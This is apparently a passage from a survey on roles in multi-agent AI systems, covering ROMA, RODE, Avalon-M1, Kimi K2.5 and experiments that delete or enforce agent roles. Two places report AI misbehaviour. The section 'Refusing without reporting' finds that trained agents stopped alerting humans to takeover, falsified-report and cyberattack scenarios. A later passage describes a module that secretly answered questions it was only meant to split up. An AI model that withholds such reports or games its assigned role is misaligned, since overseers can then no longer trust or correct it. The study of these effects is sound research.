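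*Role Evolution in Open Multi-Agent Systems as an Information Source for Trust* (2010), by Hermoso, Billhardt and Ossowski, shows how a pattern can become an expectation. In an open system, where agents come and go, an agent seldom deals with the same partner often enough to know what to expect. Hermoso and colleagues therefore add a mechanism that monitors interactions and develops a set of roles as the system runs. It assigns agents to these roles according to how well they have performed in each kind of interaction, and agents can consult the roles when choosing a partner. In the experiments, agents chose better partners this way than from their own experience alone, and newcomers benefited especially.

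Suppose the shop's owner hires checkers from a market with such a mechanism. One agent has reviewed many payment pages quickly and well, so the mechanism places it in a role for payment checkers. A shop that has never dealt with the agent hires it because of that role and plans a release around a same-day answer. The shop is now relying on a pattern in the agent's past work. The learning router also tracked how well each agent did, but only the router used those estimates, whereas in this market the agents can act on them too.

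Hermoso and colleagues deliberately treat the expectations attached to a role as predictions of what agents are likely to do, not as obligations. If the payment checker becomes slow, the mechanism can move it to another role and the shop can hire another checker. With a norm, the shop would instead hold the slow checker to the same-day answer and demand a refund or an explanation.

In practice, the two overlap. A checker that loses the role also loses its customers, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to keep answering the same day. Demotion then works as a sanction, although nobody has stated a duty. But the checker may not know which part of its conduct customers rely on, and it has no way to excuse a late answer by explaining that the test server was down. The agents could settle both points by agreeing on a rule, such as "payment changes get an answer the same day unless the test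 server is down". A late answer without that excuse would then be a breach.

A role that began by accident can also become hard for other agents to take on, because customers prefer agents that already have it. To let newcomers in, the market would need something like the learning router's exploration bonus, such as small jobs reserved for them, and customers would have to accept that a few of those jobs will go badly.

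## Can training produce roles that no designer wrote?

Only the team's total score guided the evolved robots that divided their work into dropping and collecting. Reinforcement learning uses a score in much the same way. Agents try actions and receive rewards, and a learning procedure adjusts their settings to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Several agents that learn from one shared reward may come to divide the work. They can also learn what the tasks are, whereas a threshold model needs a list of tasks to start with.

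### Learned roles in a video game

Around 2020, the agents in such teams usually shared one neural network. Each agent then learns from the experience of all the others, but the network has to hold every skill the team needs. Separate networks avoid this problem but learn slowly, because agents that do the same job must each learn it from scratch. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise in which agents share their learning to the extent that their roles are similar.

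A role in ROMA is a list of three numbers. One network computes it, with some randomness, from what the agent currently sees. A second network turns the role into the agent's rule for choosing actions. Nobody decides what the numbers mean. Besides the team's reward, training has two further objectives:

- Roles should be identifiable, so that an agent's past behaviour gives away its role. This keeps roles from changing at every new observation.
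- Roles should be specialized, so that any two agents either have similar roles or behave quite differently.

For agents i and j, the second objective requires

I(roleᵢ; historyⱼ) + d(historyᵢ, historyⱼ) > U

The first term is the mutual information between one agent's role and the other's behaviour, or how much you can learn about one from the other. The second term, d, is a learned measure of how different the two agents' behaviour is. U is a fixed threshold. With the first term alone, all agents would end up in the same role. Training also keeps d at zero for as many pairs of agents as possible, because otherwise the network could treat every pair as different.

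Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the roles at first depended on position, which helped the team form an arc around the enemy. Later they depended on health, and the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire while the injured ones shot from a distance. On a harder map, the team began to win once the unit that heals others had its own role, and it improved further when two types of soldier also took separate roles. The team never won on that map without the two role objectives.

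The forward position passes from one marine to another as their health changes, so it persists when its holder changes, as a role should. But the marines have no expectations about who should be in front, and leaving that position empty breaks no rule.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, started from the actions instead:

1. The agents act for 50,000 steps while a model learns to predict what each action does to the agent's surroundings and the team's reward.
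2. The program groups actions with similar effects. When six units faced 24 identical enemies, the groups were attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away.
3. Each group becomes a role. A selector that all agents share gives each agent a role based on what that agent has seen, and the agent can use only that role's actions until the next selection.

This is a learned form of regimentation, since an agent in the retreating role cannot attack. RODE outperformed the methods it was compared with on 10 of 14 maps, including all nine harder ones, though it usually learned more slowly on the five easy maps. Most of the advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept the roles but allowed every action in each of them. Grouping actions at random did not help either. The benefit therefore came mostly from having fewer and more relevant actions to explore. Because the learned behaviour was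 tied to roles rather than to particular agents, the system could still win half its battles with three times as many agents and no further training.

A shared reward does not show which agent earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Many StarCraft methods had special components to deal with this, but later work cast doubt on whether teams need these components. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which a standard learning method with a shared network and only the team's reward did as well as those methods. It also cites agents that learned in the same way to divide labour in a game of hide-and-seek.

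### Telling specialists from one agent that does everything

If nobody wrote the roles, an observer needs some way to tell whether the agents have really specialized. Counting how much work each agent gets isn't enough, because a program can spread work evenly among agents that are all equally good at everything. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, therefore find the agent that performs best on each input and calculate two numbers:

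specialization = MI(best agent, kind of input) / min(H(best agent), H(kind of input))

utilization = H(best agent) / ln K

MI is mutual information, K is the number of agents, and H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly something is spread. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose the shop has three agents and thirty equally common kinds of job:

| Who does each job best? | Specialization | Utilization |
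|---|---|---|
| Each agent is best at ten kinds | 1 | 1 |
| A is best at 28 kinds, B and C at one each | 1 | 0.27 |
| Each agent is best at a random third of the jobs of every kind | 0 | 1 |
| A is best at everything | 0 | 0 |

Only the first team has a balanced division of labour. The second team would look perfect if we measured only specialization, and the third would look perfect if we measured only utilization.

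Davtyan and colleagues applied these measures to four initially identical networks that learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The images came from six collections, including aerial photographs, faces and flowers, but the networks never saw which collection an image belonged to. The last column gives the score when the best agent handles each image:

| Team | Specialization | Utilization | Score |
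|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | – | – | 0.653 |
| Four agents, images divided at random | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| Four agents, one learned router | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.678 |
| Four agents, each with its own router | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.668 |

The teams of four agents did better than the single agent only when their members specialized by content. When the images were divided randomly, each agent learned from a quarter of them and became a slightly worse generalist.

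In the last team, each agent's router chooses a colleague to help with an image, and training rewards the router according to how much that help improves its agent's result. On 98% of the images, every other agent's router favoured the agent that was best. This is closer to a role than the ants' division of labour, because the agents rely on a particular colleague for a particular kind of work, though they have no way to object if that colleague does it badly.

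The designers did have to penalize uneven routing. Without the penalty, the routers soon sent nearly everything to one agent, which became the best on 90% of the images. Specialization fell to 0.08 and utilization to 0.25. The division of labour therefore depended on the designers' settings, much as it did in the ant simulations.

### A company of language models

In all these systems, an observer has to work out what the roles are. Language models can write them down. In Avalon-M1, a system from the company General Reasoning, a team works on a task as follows:

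1. A chief agent, which Zarov and colleagues call the CEO, receives the task and a limit on the number of specialists, at most eight.
2. It plans the team, writes a title and a description for each role, hires the specialists and decides which tools each may use. It can hire and fire throughout the task.
3. The specialists work at the same time in a shared workspace. They exchange messages, and each can read the full record of any colleague's work.
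4. The work stops when the chief finishes, the task ends or time runs out, and the team receives one total reward.

All the agents run on the same model with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A lead engineer and a tester therefore differ only in the text they have received and produced.

To learn, the system usually makes 16 attempts at a task and compares each team's reward with the average. If a team did better than average, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely in future, including the chief's role descriptions. If teams with a tester tend to beat teams without one, the chief learns to hire testers and the testers learn to test. Because the system doesn't calculate how much each agent contributed, an idle specialist on a good team gets the same credit as its colleagues, which makes the learning signal noisy. Zarov and colleagues compensated by learning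 from many attempts at once.

The model trained for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, which ranged from building software to running simulated businesses. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, made it worthwhile to work in parallel. The chief also lost reward if it hired fewer specialists than it was allowed. The designers therefore made sure there would be a team but left the choice of roles to the chief.

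In the 15 environments where teams built software, lead roles, such as lead engineer, rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, and the share of verification roles rose by 13.5. At first, 71% of the teams' plans gave different parts of the program to different builders, but by the end only 36% did. Plans in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Across all environments, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%.

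On software tests not used in training, the changes were in the same direction but smaller. Building roles fell by 7.7 points, while lead roles rose by 4.8 and verification roles by 5.1. Other kinds of work produced other roles. For example, chiefs in business simulations hired more risk managers.

The lead engineers made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists and used only 6.5% of their calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest, so they were not managers in the usual sense. But the others organized their work around the leads. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the chief read it 25 times as often as any other specialist's. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others assist.

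This is fairly good evidence of a role in the full sense, because the role has a written description and the other agents rely on the agent that holds it. In one report to the chief, a lead engineer also listed the remaining faults in a chess program and named the colleague responsible for each. Researchers could get stronger evidence by stopping a lead halfway through a task, as in the test for threshold agents.

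It is less clear how far reinforcement learning created these roles. "Lead engineer" and "verifier" are ordinary job titles, and the model had already learned from a great deal of text about human companies and from 38,374 examples produced by another language model. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that human habits in the training text may have shaped the results. The safest reading is that the model had already learned many possible roles, and that reinforcement learning changed which of them it used and how.

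### How much the organization helped

With eight specialists, the trained model did better than the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average across all 16. Part of that advantage comes simply from doing more work. Zarov and colleagues therefore made a single agent keep working until it had written as much text as the whole organization. They also ran eight agents separately and had the model choose the best of their answers. Four benchmarks illustrate how much the results varied:

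| Benchmark | One agent | Organization of eight | One agent, same amount of text | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Searching for hard-to-find facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the organization beat a single agent, giving the single agent more time closed about four fifths of the gap. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the organization on average. They did better than the organization when one of eight attempts was likely to succeed and the model could recognize the successful one, while the organization did better when the work had to be divided or combined. The organization's clearer benefit was speed, as the single agent took about three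 times as long to reach similar scores and the separate agents almost twice as long.

Training also seems to help models make use of an organization. Two other models without this training scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower on average in the same eight-specialist set-up than they did alone, though this may only be because they were unfamiliar with the software. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model only as a single agent, or test how much any role contributed, so the rise in lead engineers that accompanied better scores may not have caused them.

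### Refusing without reporting

A shared reward could also teach agents to put the team ahead of everyone outside it. Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model from ten points in training on three scenarios, with 30 runs of each scenario per version:

| Scenario | Did the agents refuse to take part? | Did they report it to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | Always | In every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
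| Signing a falsified safety report | At least 99% of agents refused | 68% of agents at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, and 53% at step 200 |
| Joining other agents in a cyberattack | Always | In 77% of runs at step 50, at most 3% from step 150, and none from step 186 |

The agents therefore still almost always refused, but in two of the three scenarios their reporting fell and did not recover. They usually still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, though the share fell to 70% by step 200.

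Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because training generally does not strengthen a duty that never affects the reward. If it is right, an owner who wants agents to report problems should reward reporting during training, as Zarov and colleagues plan to try, or write the duty into every role and check that agents fulfil it.

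Even with a shared reward in training, the agents' cooperation evidently also depended on enforcement. In a game where each agent decided how much to pay into a common fund, average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to only about half. When agents could punish those who paid too little, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

### Training only the agent at the top

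Kimi K2.5, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in early 2026, learned to manage helpers in a different way. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that splits up a task, creates helpers and combines their results. Training changes only the orchestrator. The helpers run on fixed earlier versions of the model, because whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each helper did. Moonshot avoided the credit assignment problem that Zarov and colleagues accepted as noise.

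The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating helpers) + λ₂ × (helpers finishing their subtasks) + (quality of the result)

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. The second part discourages it from collecting reward by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

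Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest helper at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three helpers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Giving a fourth helper another short job doesn't reduce the count, but splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces it to 16. The orchestrator can therefore get more done within the limit by dividing the work evenly.

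The helpers raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so better use of limited memory accounts for about four fifths of the gain. On a broader search test, the helpers raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached given scores three to four and a half times as fast as a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, though outsiders lack the details to reproduce the training. Its successor, K2.6, can run up to 300 helpers, compared with 100 for K2.5.

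### New roles, handed down from the top

Kimi advertises K2.5's helpers as working "without predefined roles" and gives AI researcher, physics researcher and fact checker as examples of roles the orchestrator creates. No designer wrote these roles, but the helpers don't choose them either, because the orchestrator assigns them. *SwarmBench* (2026) includes this assignment in its definition of an agent swarm, in which a single orchestrator gives each helper a role description, a model, a set of tools and the information for its subtask.

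Avalon-M1 and Kimi K2.5 are therefore like the shop's managing agent, whose helpers have endogenous but centralized roles. RODE is closer to the shop's fixed list, since its roles are set before a battle starts and agents switch between them during it. But its list comes from training, not from a designer.

| System | Where does the content come from? | Who decides the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| ROMA | Training, without written descriptions | A shared network, from each agent's own view |
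| RODE | Training, as groups of actions | A shared selector, from each agent's own view |
| Avalon-M1 | The chief agent, in writing | The chief agent |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator, in writing | The orchestrator |

Training also makes it harder to say whether roles form before or during a run. The chief in Avalon-M1 writes its role descriptions during the run, but its tendency to hire a lead engineer comes from thousands of earlier runs. This matters for accountability because the shop's owner could read the descriptions, but not the reasons the chief prefers them.

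The specialists in Avalon-M1 have more influence over their roles than Kimi K2.5's helpers do, because they work together throughout the task and choose whose work to read and whom to help. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training. The lead engineer's central position may therefore result partly from its colleagues' choices as well as from the chief's description. Researchers would have to remove the chief to separate these two influences. Zarov and colleagues suggest starting with a group of agents that organize themselves, which would show whether lead engineers still appear when no agent has the authority to hire one.

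## Do assigned roles help teams of language models?

The chief in Avalon-M1 wrote a role description for every specialist it hired, but nobody tested its teams without those descriptions. The test is simpler when a designer has written the roles, because researchers can delete them, keep the models and the number of calls the same, and see what changes.

Designers of language-model teams began with job titles. In CAMEL (2023), one model gave instructions and another carried them out, for example as a stock trader and a Python programmer. ChatDev, from the same year, simulated a software company whose executives, programmers and testers talked their way through fixed stages of a project. MetaGPT fixed the procedure in more detail. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes the steps in its 2023 version:

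1. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document.
2. The architect designs the system and decides which files it needs.
3. The project manager writes a list of tasks.
4. The engineer writes the files one at a time.
5. The quality engineer writes tests, runs the code and fixes errors, for up to five rounds.

Each agent acts only when it receives particular kinds of message. The agents also have first names (the architect is Bob), which are part of their personas and don't affect their duties.

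*MetaGPT* (2023) models the procedure on the standard operating procedures of human teams. According to the survey *LLMs Working in Harmony* (2025), it was meant to prevent the inconsistencies and invented facts that build up when designers simply chain models together. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, give a more general reason for dividing work into roles. A single agent that does everything may have conflicting instructions and objectives, and its jobs compete for the limited amount of text it can consider.

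### How often agents leave their roles

These arguments depend on agents keeping to their roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Human experts worked out a list of failure types from 150 records, and a language model then applied the list to 1,642 records. One type is disobeying the role specification, which means that an agent ignores the responsibilities or limits of its role and may behave like a different member of the team. This type made up only 1.5% of the failures.

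Yet better role specifications raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with no change of model. One possible explanation is that when an agent follows a badly written role, the resulting failure is counted in a different category.

Counting failures also misses departures from a role that do no visible harm. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning in which one module had to split a question into smaller ones for a separate solver. The module learned to write the answer into them instead. The system became more accurate, so nobody looking only at its score would have noticed. When training also held the module to its role, 86% of the improvement disappeared.

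The 1.5% may not apply to agents with different owners either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that in each system Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents shared a workspace and a program coordinated them. Agents that keep their information private can fail in other ways too, for example when nobody discovers that one of them has the skill a task needs.

### A team with its roles deleted

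The most careful test so far of what roles contribute comes from Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*. Their team has three agents, which work in a fixed order:

- The planner breaks the problem into steps. It must not calculate anything or state an answer.
- The executor carries out the plan and gives an answer.
- The reviewer criticizes the answer and either approves it or declines to.

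One pass through all three is a cycle, and the team has at most six cycles per problem. If the reviewer approves, the answer goes to an evaluator, a language model that has the correct solution. The evaluator either passes the answer, which ends the work, or fails it and gives a hint. If the reviewer declines, the team starts another cycle without outside feedback.

Yang and colleagues tested three models (gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3) on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. In each team, the same model played all three agents. They also ran gemma-4 and gpt-oss on 574 college science problems from SciBench.

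The team without roles received one short instruction in place of the three role prompts: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Every agent also had to give its current best answer and say whether the team should submit. The order, the limit on calls and the evaluator stayed the same, and the third agent still decided whether to submit.

To measure specialization, Yang and colleagues counted the first cycles in which all three agents gave an answer of their own. In such a cycle, the team is really three solvers in a row. The results on Omni-MATH were:

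| Model | All three answered, with roles | All three answered, without roles | First answer correct, with roles | First answer correct, without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 0% | 97.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss | 12.0% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

The roles therefore produced a division of labour, but almost entirely because the planner was told not to answer. It answered in at most 18% of first cycles with this instruction and in about 90% or more without it. The executor nearly always answered in both teams, and the reviewer often stated an answer even with its role. Part of the planner's change must come from the new prompt used for the team without roles, in which every agent was asked for an answer, so that team's figures don't show how models behave without instructions.

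But the division of labour did not improve the first answer. With gemma-4, both teams got exactly 1,284 of the 1,600 problems right at the first attempt, and gpt-oss did about five points better without roles. This is not very surprising, because a model has the same mathematical ability whether it is planning or calculating. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may have gained from solving each problem several times, since its answers vary between attempts, but they did not test this.

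The "first answer" here is the first one the team submits. By then, the team with roles had often discussed it for several cycles, with the reviewer sending it back each time, but it was no more likely to be correct.

### The reviewer's power to withhold an answer

The teams differed much more after a wrong first answer. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the team with roles went on to solve 22.2% of the problems it first got wrong, while the team without roles solved 60.9%. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the team without roles later solved 89 that the team with roles did not, and the reverse happened on 4. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them. The team without roles also corrected its wrong first answers more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

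Suppose the correct answer is 48 and the executor arrives at 36. If the reviewer approves 36, the evaluator rejects it and gives a hint, and the team has five cycles left to use the hint. If the reviewer declines, the team still uses up a cycle, and the agents keep discussing 36 without knowing for certain that it is wrong. If the reviewer declines six times, the team learns nothing from the evaluator.

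Something like this happened often. The table covers the problems on which a team's first graded answer was wrong:

| Model and benchmark | Submissions per problem, with roles | Submissions per problem, without roles | Share of problems the team with roles never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 27% |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 11% |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 74% |
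| gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3% |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1% |

The reviewer's prompt told it not to approve in a cycle that had just received a fail. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, this instruction accounts for only 19% of the cycles in which the reviewer declined to approve. More than half of the cycles in which it declined came before the evaluator had seen anything. In later cycles, when the reviewer was free to approve, it still declined 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the team without roles. Yang and colleagues think an agent told to criticize will probably look for faults until it finds some.

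To test this explanation, they kept every role prompt word for word but had the program submit the team's answer in each cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They ran this version with gemma-4 on 400 of the Omni-MATH problems. The team recovered on 61.3% of its failures, up from 19.8%, and its final accuracy rose from 81.8% to 91.0%. The team without roles recovered on 54.9% of its failures on the same problems. Among the problems that both teams first got wrong, each team recovered on seven that the other did not.

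The reviewer would still have approved about one answer per failed problem, much as before, but its approval no longer decided anything. In Boella and van der Torre's terms, Yang and colleagues had removed one of the role's powers and kept its duties. Most of the damage seems to have come from that power, since the team did well with its planner, executor and reviewer all still working.

This explanation is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that the two teams use feedback equally well. For each problem, Yang and colleagues also cut off the record of the team without roles once it had as many verdicts as the team with roles had received. The difference in recovery then shrank to 0.9 percentage points in favour of roles, which could easily be due to chance. But the comparison is crude, because neither team had a chance to recover if the team with roles received only one verdict and it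 was a fail. This was true of most of the gemma-4 pairs. After a correction for a scoring fault, the team with roles led by a small but statistically significant 2.9 points.

The design also favours teams that submit often. The evaluator knows the right answer, and teams can consult it without penalty and get a hint after every failure. It also stops the team as soon as an answer is correct, so the team can't spoil a correct answer by revising it. Few real teams have such an evaluator. If each submission were a release to customers, a reviewer that held back doubtful work might be worth its delays. Yang and colleagues make this point, but did not measure the cost of evaluation.

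The main comparison was also exploratory. Yang and colleagues added the team without roles but with feedback after they had fixed their original plan and data, though they wrote down its design and main analysis before running it. A repeat with gemma-4 gave similar results. They ran the forced submissions only once, with one model. The teams also saw the feedback in different places, one in the role instructions and the other in the shared history. Leaked answers are a less serious worry, because at most 2.3% of failing verdicts came with a hint that contained the answer word for word, and leaving out the affected gemma-4 problems changed recovery by about one point.

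In an earlier version of the experiment, the team without roles did not see the evaluator's replies, because the place for them was in the role prompts. With gemma-4, this team repeated the same answer to the end in most of its failures and recovered from only 5.1% of them, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. The difference came from the feedback, so the comparison would have wrongly suggested that roles help teams correct their mistakes.

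These results don't show that three agents are better than one. With gemma-4, the team with roles was 2.3 points less accurate than a single agent with the same limit on calls, and with gpt-oss the difference was small enough to be chance. The single-agent results came from an earlier set of runs, so the comparison is rough.

### Enforcing the roles

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the roles would work better under a form of regimentation, with agents unable to break them. The planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer. The executor received only the problem and the finished plan. The reviewer could accept the executor's answer or criticize it, but had nowhere to write one of its own.

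With the form, the planner never stated a final answer, but it could still do the calculations. A language model that judged a sample of first cycles found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them.

Recovery rose, although only the increase for Llama-3.3 was statistically significant:

| Model | Recovery, role prompts only | Recovery, enforced roles | Runs that never finished | Change in final accuracy |
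|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 22.2% | 31.4% | 8.0% | −2.25 points |
| gpt-oss | 32.4% | 39.5% | 9.9% | −0.5 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 1.4% | 13.9% | 17.0% | +1.75 points |

The reviewer approved more often when it had to choose from fixed options, so the team received more feedback. But many runs ended early because an agent kept producing messages that didn't fit the required form, and these losses cancelled out the gain in recovery. Of the three changes in final accuracy, only the fall for gemma-4 is clearly larger than chance would explain.

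Yang and colleagues decided in advance to count unfinished runs as wrong, which is the sensible rule for anyone who needs an answer to every problem. If those runs are left out, enforcement seems to help all three models, and the weakest one most, but this comparison is misleading because it includes only the runs that finished.

Part of the trouble with gemma-4 was missing information. When the executor could see the shared history again, fewer runs failed and accuracy was 4.5 points higher than with the stricter version. The same change did not help gpt-oss. A designer enforcing a role should check that the format blocks only the forbidden act and doesn't remove anything the agent needs.

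### A job title or a way of working

The planner, executor and reviewer had real duties, but many role prompts contain little more than a job title. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested the effect of such titles. They distinguish roles that give an agent an identity, such as "data scientist", from roles that give it a capability, in the form of a procedure or a tool.

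They asked GPT-4o-mini, working as a single agent, to write programs that make predictions from five sets of data. The agent had either no title or one of four: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. In some runs it also received a procedure written by experts, and in others a tool that described the data, for example by listing how many values were missing. Orogat and colleagues ran the resulting programs and scored their predictions. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, for the four tasks that involved sorting items into categories:

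| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| A procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| A procedure and a title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| The tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| The tool and a title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

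A title alone made almost no difference, and asking the agent to plan first did not help either. The procedure improved results on all four tasks, and most of that gain occurred even without a title. The perfect scores on Yelp are a little suspicious, since real data seldom allow them. The procedure may have led the programs to use information that gives the answer away, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

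The tool helped a great deal on WiFi, did almost nothing on Yelp and Volkert, and made the results on EU-IT worse. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a capability helps only when it constrains how the agent works. This fits the procedure's results well, but not the tool's result on WiFi, because the tool prescribed no way of working. Their more practical advice, to use a tool when the agent lacks information and a procedure when it lacks a method, fits all four tasks better.

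They ran each combination only once, so the differences between titles within a row may be chance. They also used a single, fairly weak model, and acknowledge that models that follow instructions better may react differently to titles. Stronger models may also need the procedure less if they already know how to prepare data. Still, nothing in the results suggests that calling the shop's checker "a meticulous engineer" would help it find more faults, whereas telling it to test a discount code with an empty basket, an expired date and two codes at once probably would.

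### Where assigned roles should still help

Yang and colleagues gave all three agents the same model, problem and history, and no agent had tools that the others lacked. Under those conditions, any agent can do any other's work, so dividing the labour has little benefit. Most of the reasons for assigning roles apply when the agents differ.

Agents in a team may have different tools. If only the checker can reach the test server, changes have to get to the checker, and a named role shows the other agents where to send them. Orogat and colleagues allow that titles may be useful for directing work this way, even though they don't improve the work itself.

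Agents can also be given different information. A checker that has read the builder's reasoning may be too ready to accept it, so the owner might show the checker only the request and the finished code. Yang and colleagues did not test this kind of independence, because the reviewer in their team with role prompts could read everything the other agents had written. Separate roles are unavoidable when some information is confidential, such as the authors' names in a blind review.

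Permissions are the strongest case for assigned roles. The shop's ban on self-approval keeps a single faulty or manipulated agent from changing the live site. The ban can be worthwhile even if it never raises the average quality of the code, because it prevents rare disasters that accuracy benchmarks do not measure.

The experiments suggest that the owner should be careful about which steps need the checker's approval. If the builder needs approval even to run the automatic tests, the checker may block a test that would have revealed the builder's mistake. The owner could let the builder test freely on a copy of the site, send the results to all three agents, and require the checker's approval only for the release, since a failed test on the copy does little harm but a faulty release can drive away customers.

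Finally, the agents may run on different models, which makes the checker less likely to miss the same errors as the builder. The learning router in Symphony-Coord provides some evidence that matching work to different agents helps. To find out whether fixed roles have the same benefit, researchers would have to repeat the role-deletion experiment with a different model in each role.

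## What happens when language models choose their own roles?

Yang and colleagues removed the roles from a team but did not ask its agents to invent new ones. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let agents invent their own roles as part of a study of more than 20,000 runs, with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina advises designers to give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but no roles. The results support one of the protocols fairly well, but give much less support to the claim that agents gain from choosing their own roles.

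### Four protocols

A protocol here is a set of rules about when each agent acts and what it can see. The four main ones are:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and assigns roles to the others, which then work at the same time, much like the specialists under Avalon-M1's chief.
- Acting in turn: the agents work in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role and contributes, or sits the task out.
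- Announcing first: all agents state at the same time which role they intend to take. They read one another's intentions, then make a final choice and work.
- Choosing at once: the agents can read which roles everyone took in earlier tasks, but not what the others are doing now. They all choose and work simultaneously.

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a page where customers can return goods. If the three agents act in turn, the first might plan the page, the second might read the plan and write the code, and the third might notice that nobody has tested it. If they choose their roles at the same time, all three might write code.

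Dochkina's tasks were synthetic office problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used eight agents on the two hardest of four levels of task. A later comparison used 16 agents on the second-hardest level, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

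| Protocol | Pilot, GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.713 |
| Acting in turn | 0.724 | 0.875 | 0.829 | 0.800 |
| Announcing first | 0.510 | – | – | – |
| Choosing at once | 0.503 | – | – | – |

Acting in turn beat the coordinator by 14% with Claude and by about 12% with the other two models. It beat choosing at once by 44%, but that figure comes only from the pilot, which used one small model. On the hardest tasks, the later teams scored between 0.58 and 0.63 when they acted in turn, but Dochkina gives no coordinator scores for comparison.

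### Why agents that choose at once choose alike

Dochkina attributes the low score of agents that chose their roles simultaneously to duplicated roles. Yuan, Fang and colleagues show in *Theory of Scene* (2026) how easily identical agents duplicate one another. In their simplest test, two copies of a model had to collect eight coloured balls in ten steps. They acted at the same time and could not exchange messages, and if both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never completed the task. Both agents saw the same scene and picked the same ball, and after each collision they changed their choices in the same way. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which ball.

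Randomness helps only up to a point. If N agents choose independently among K options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

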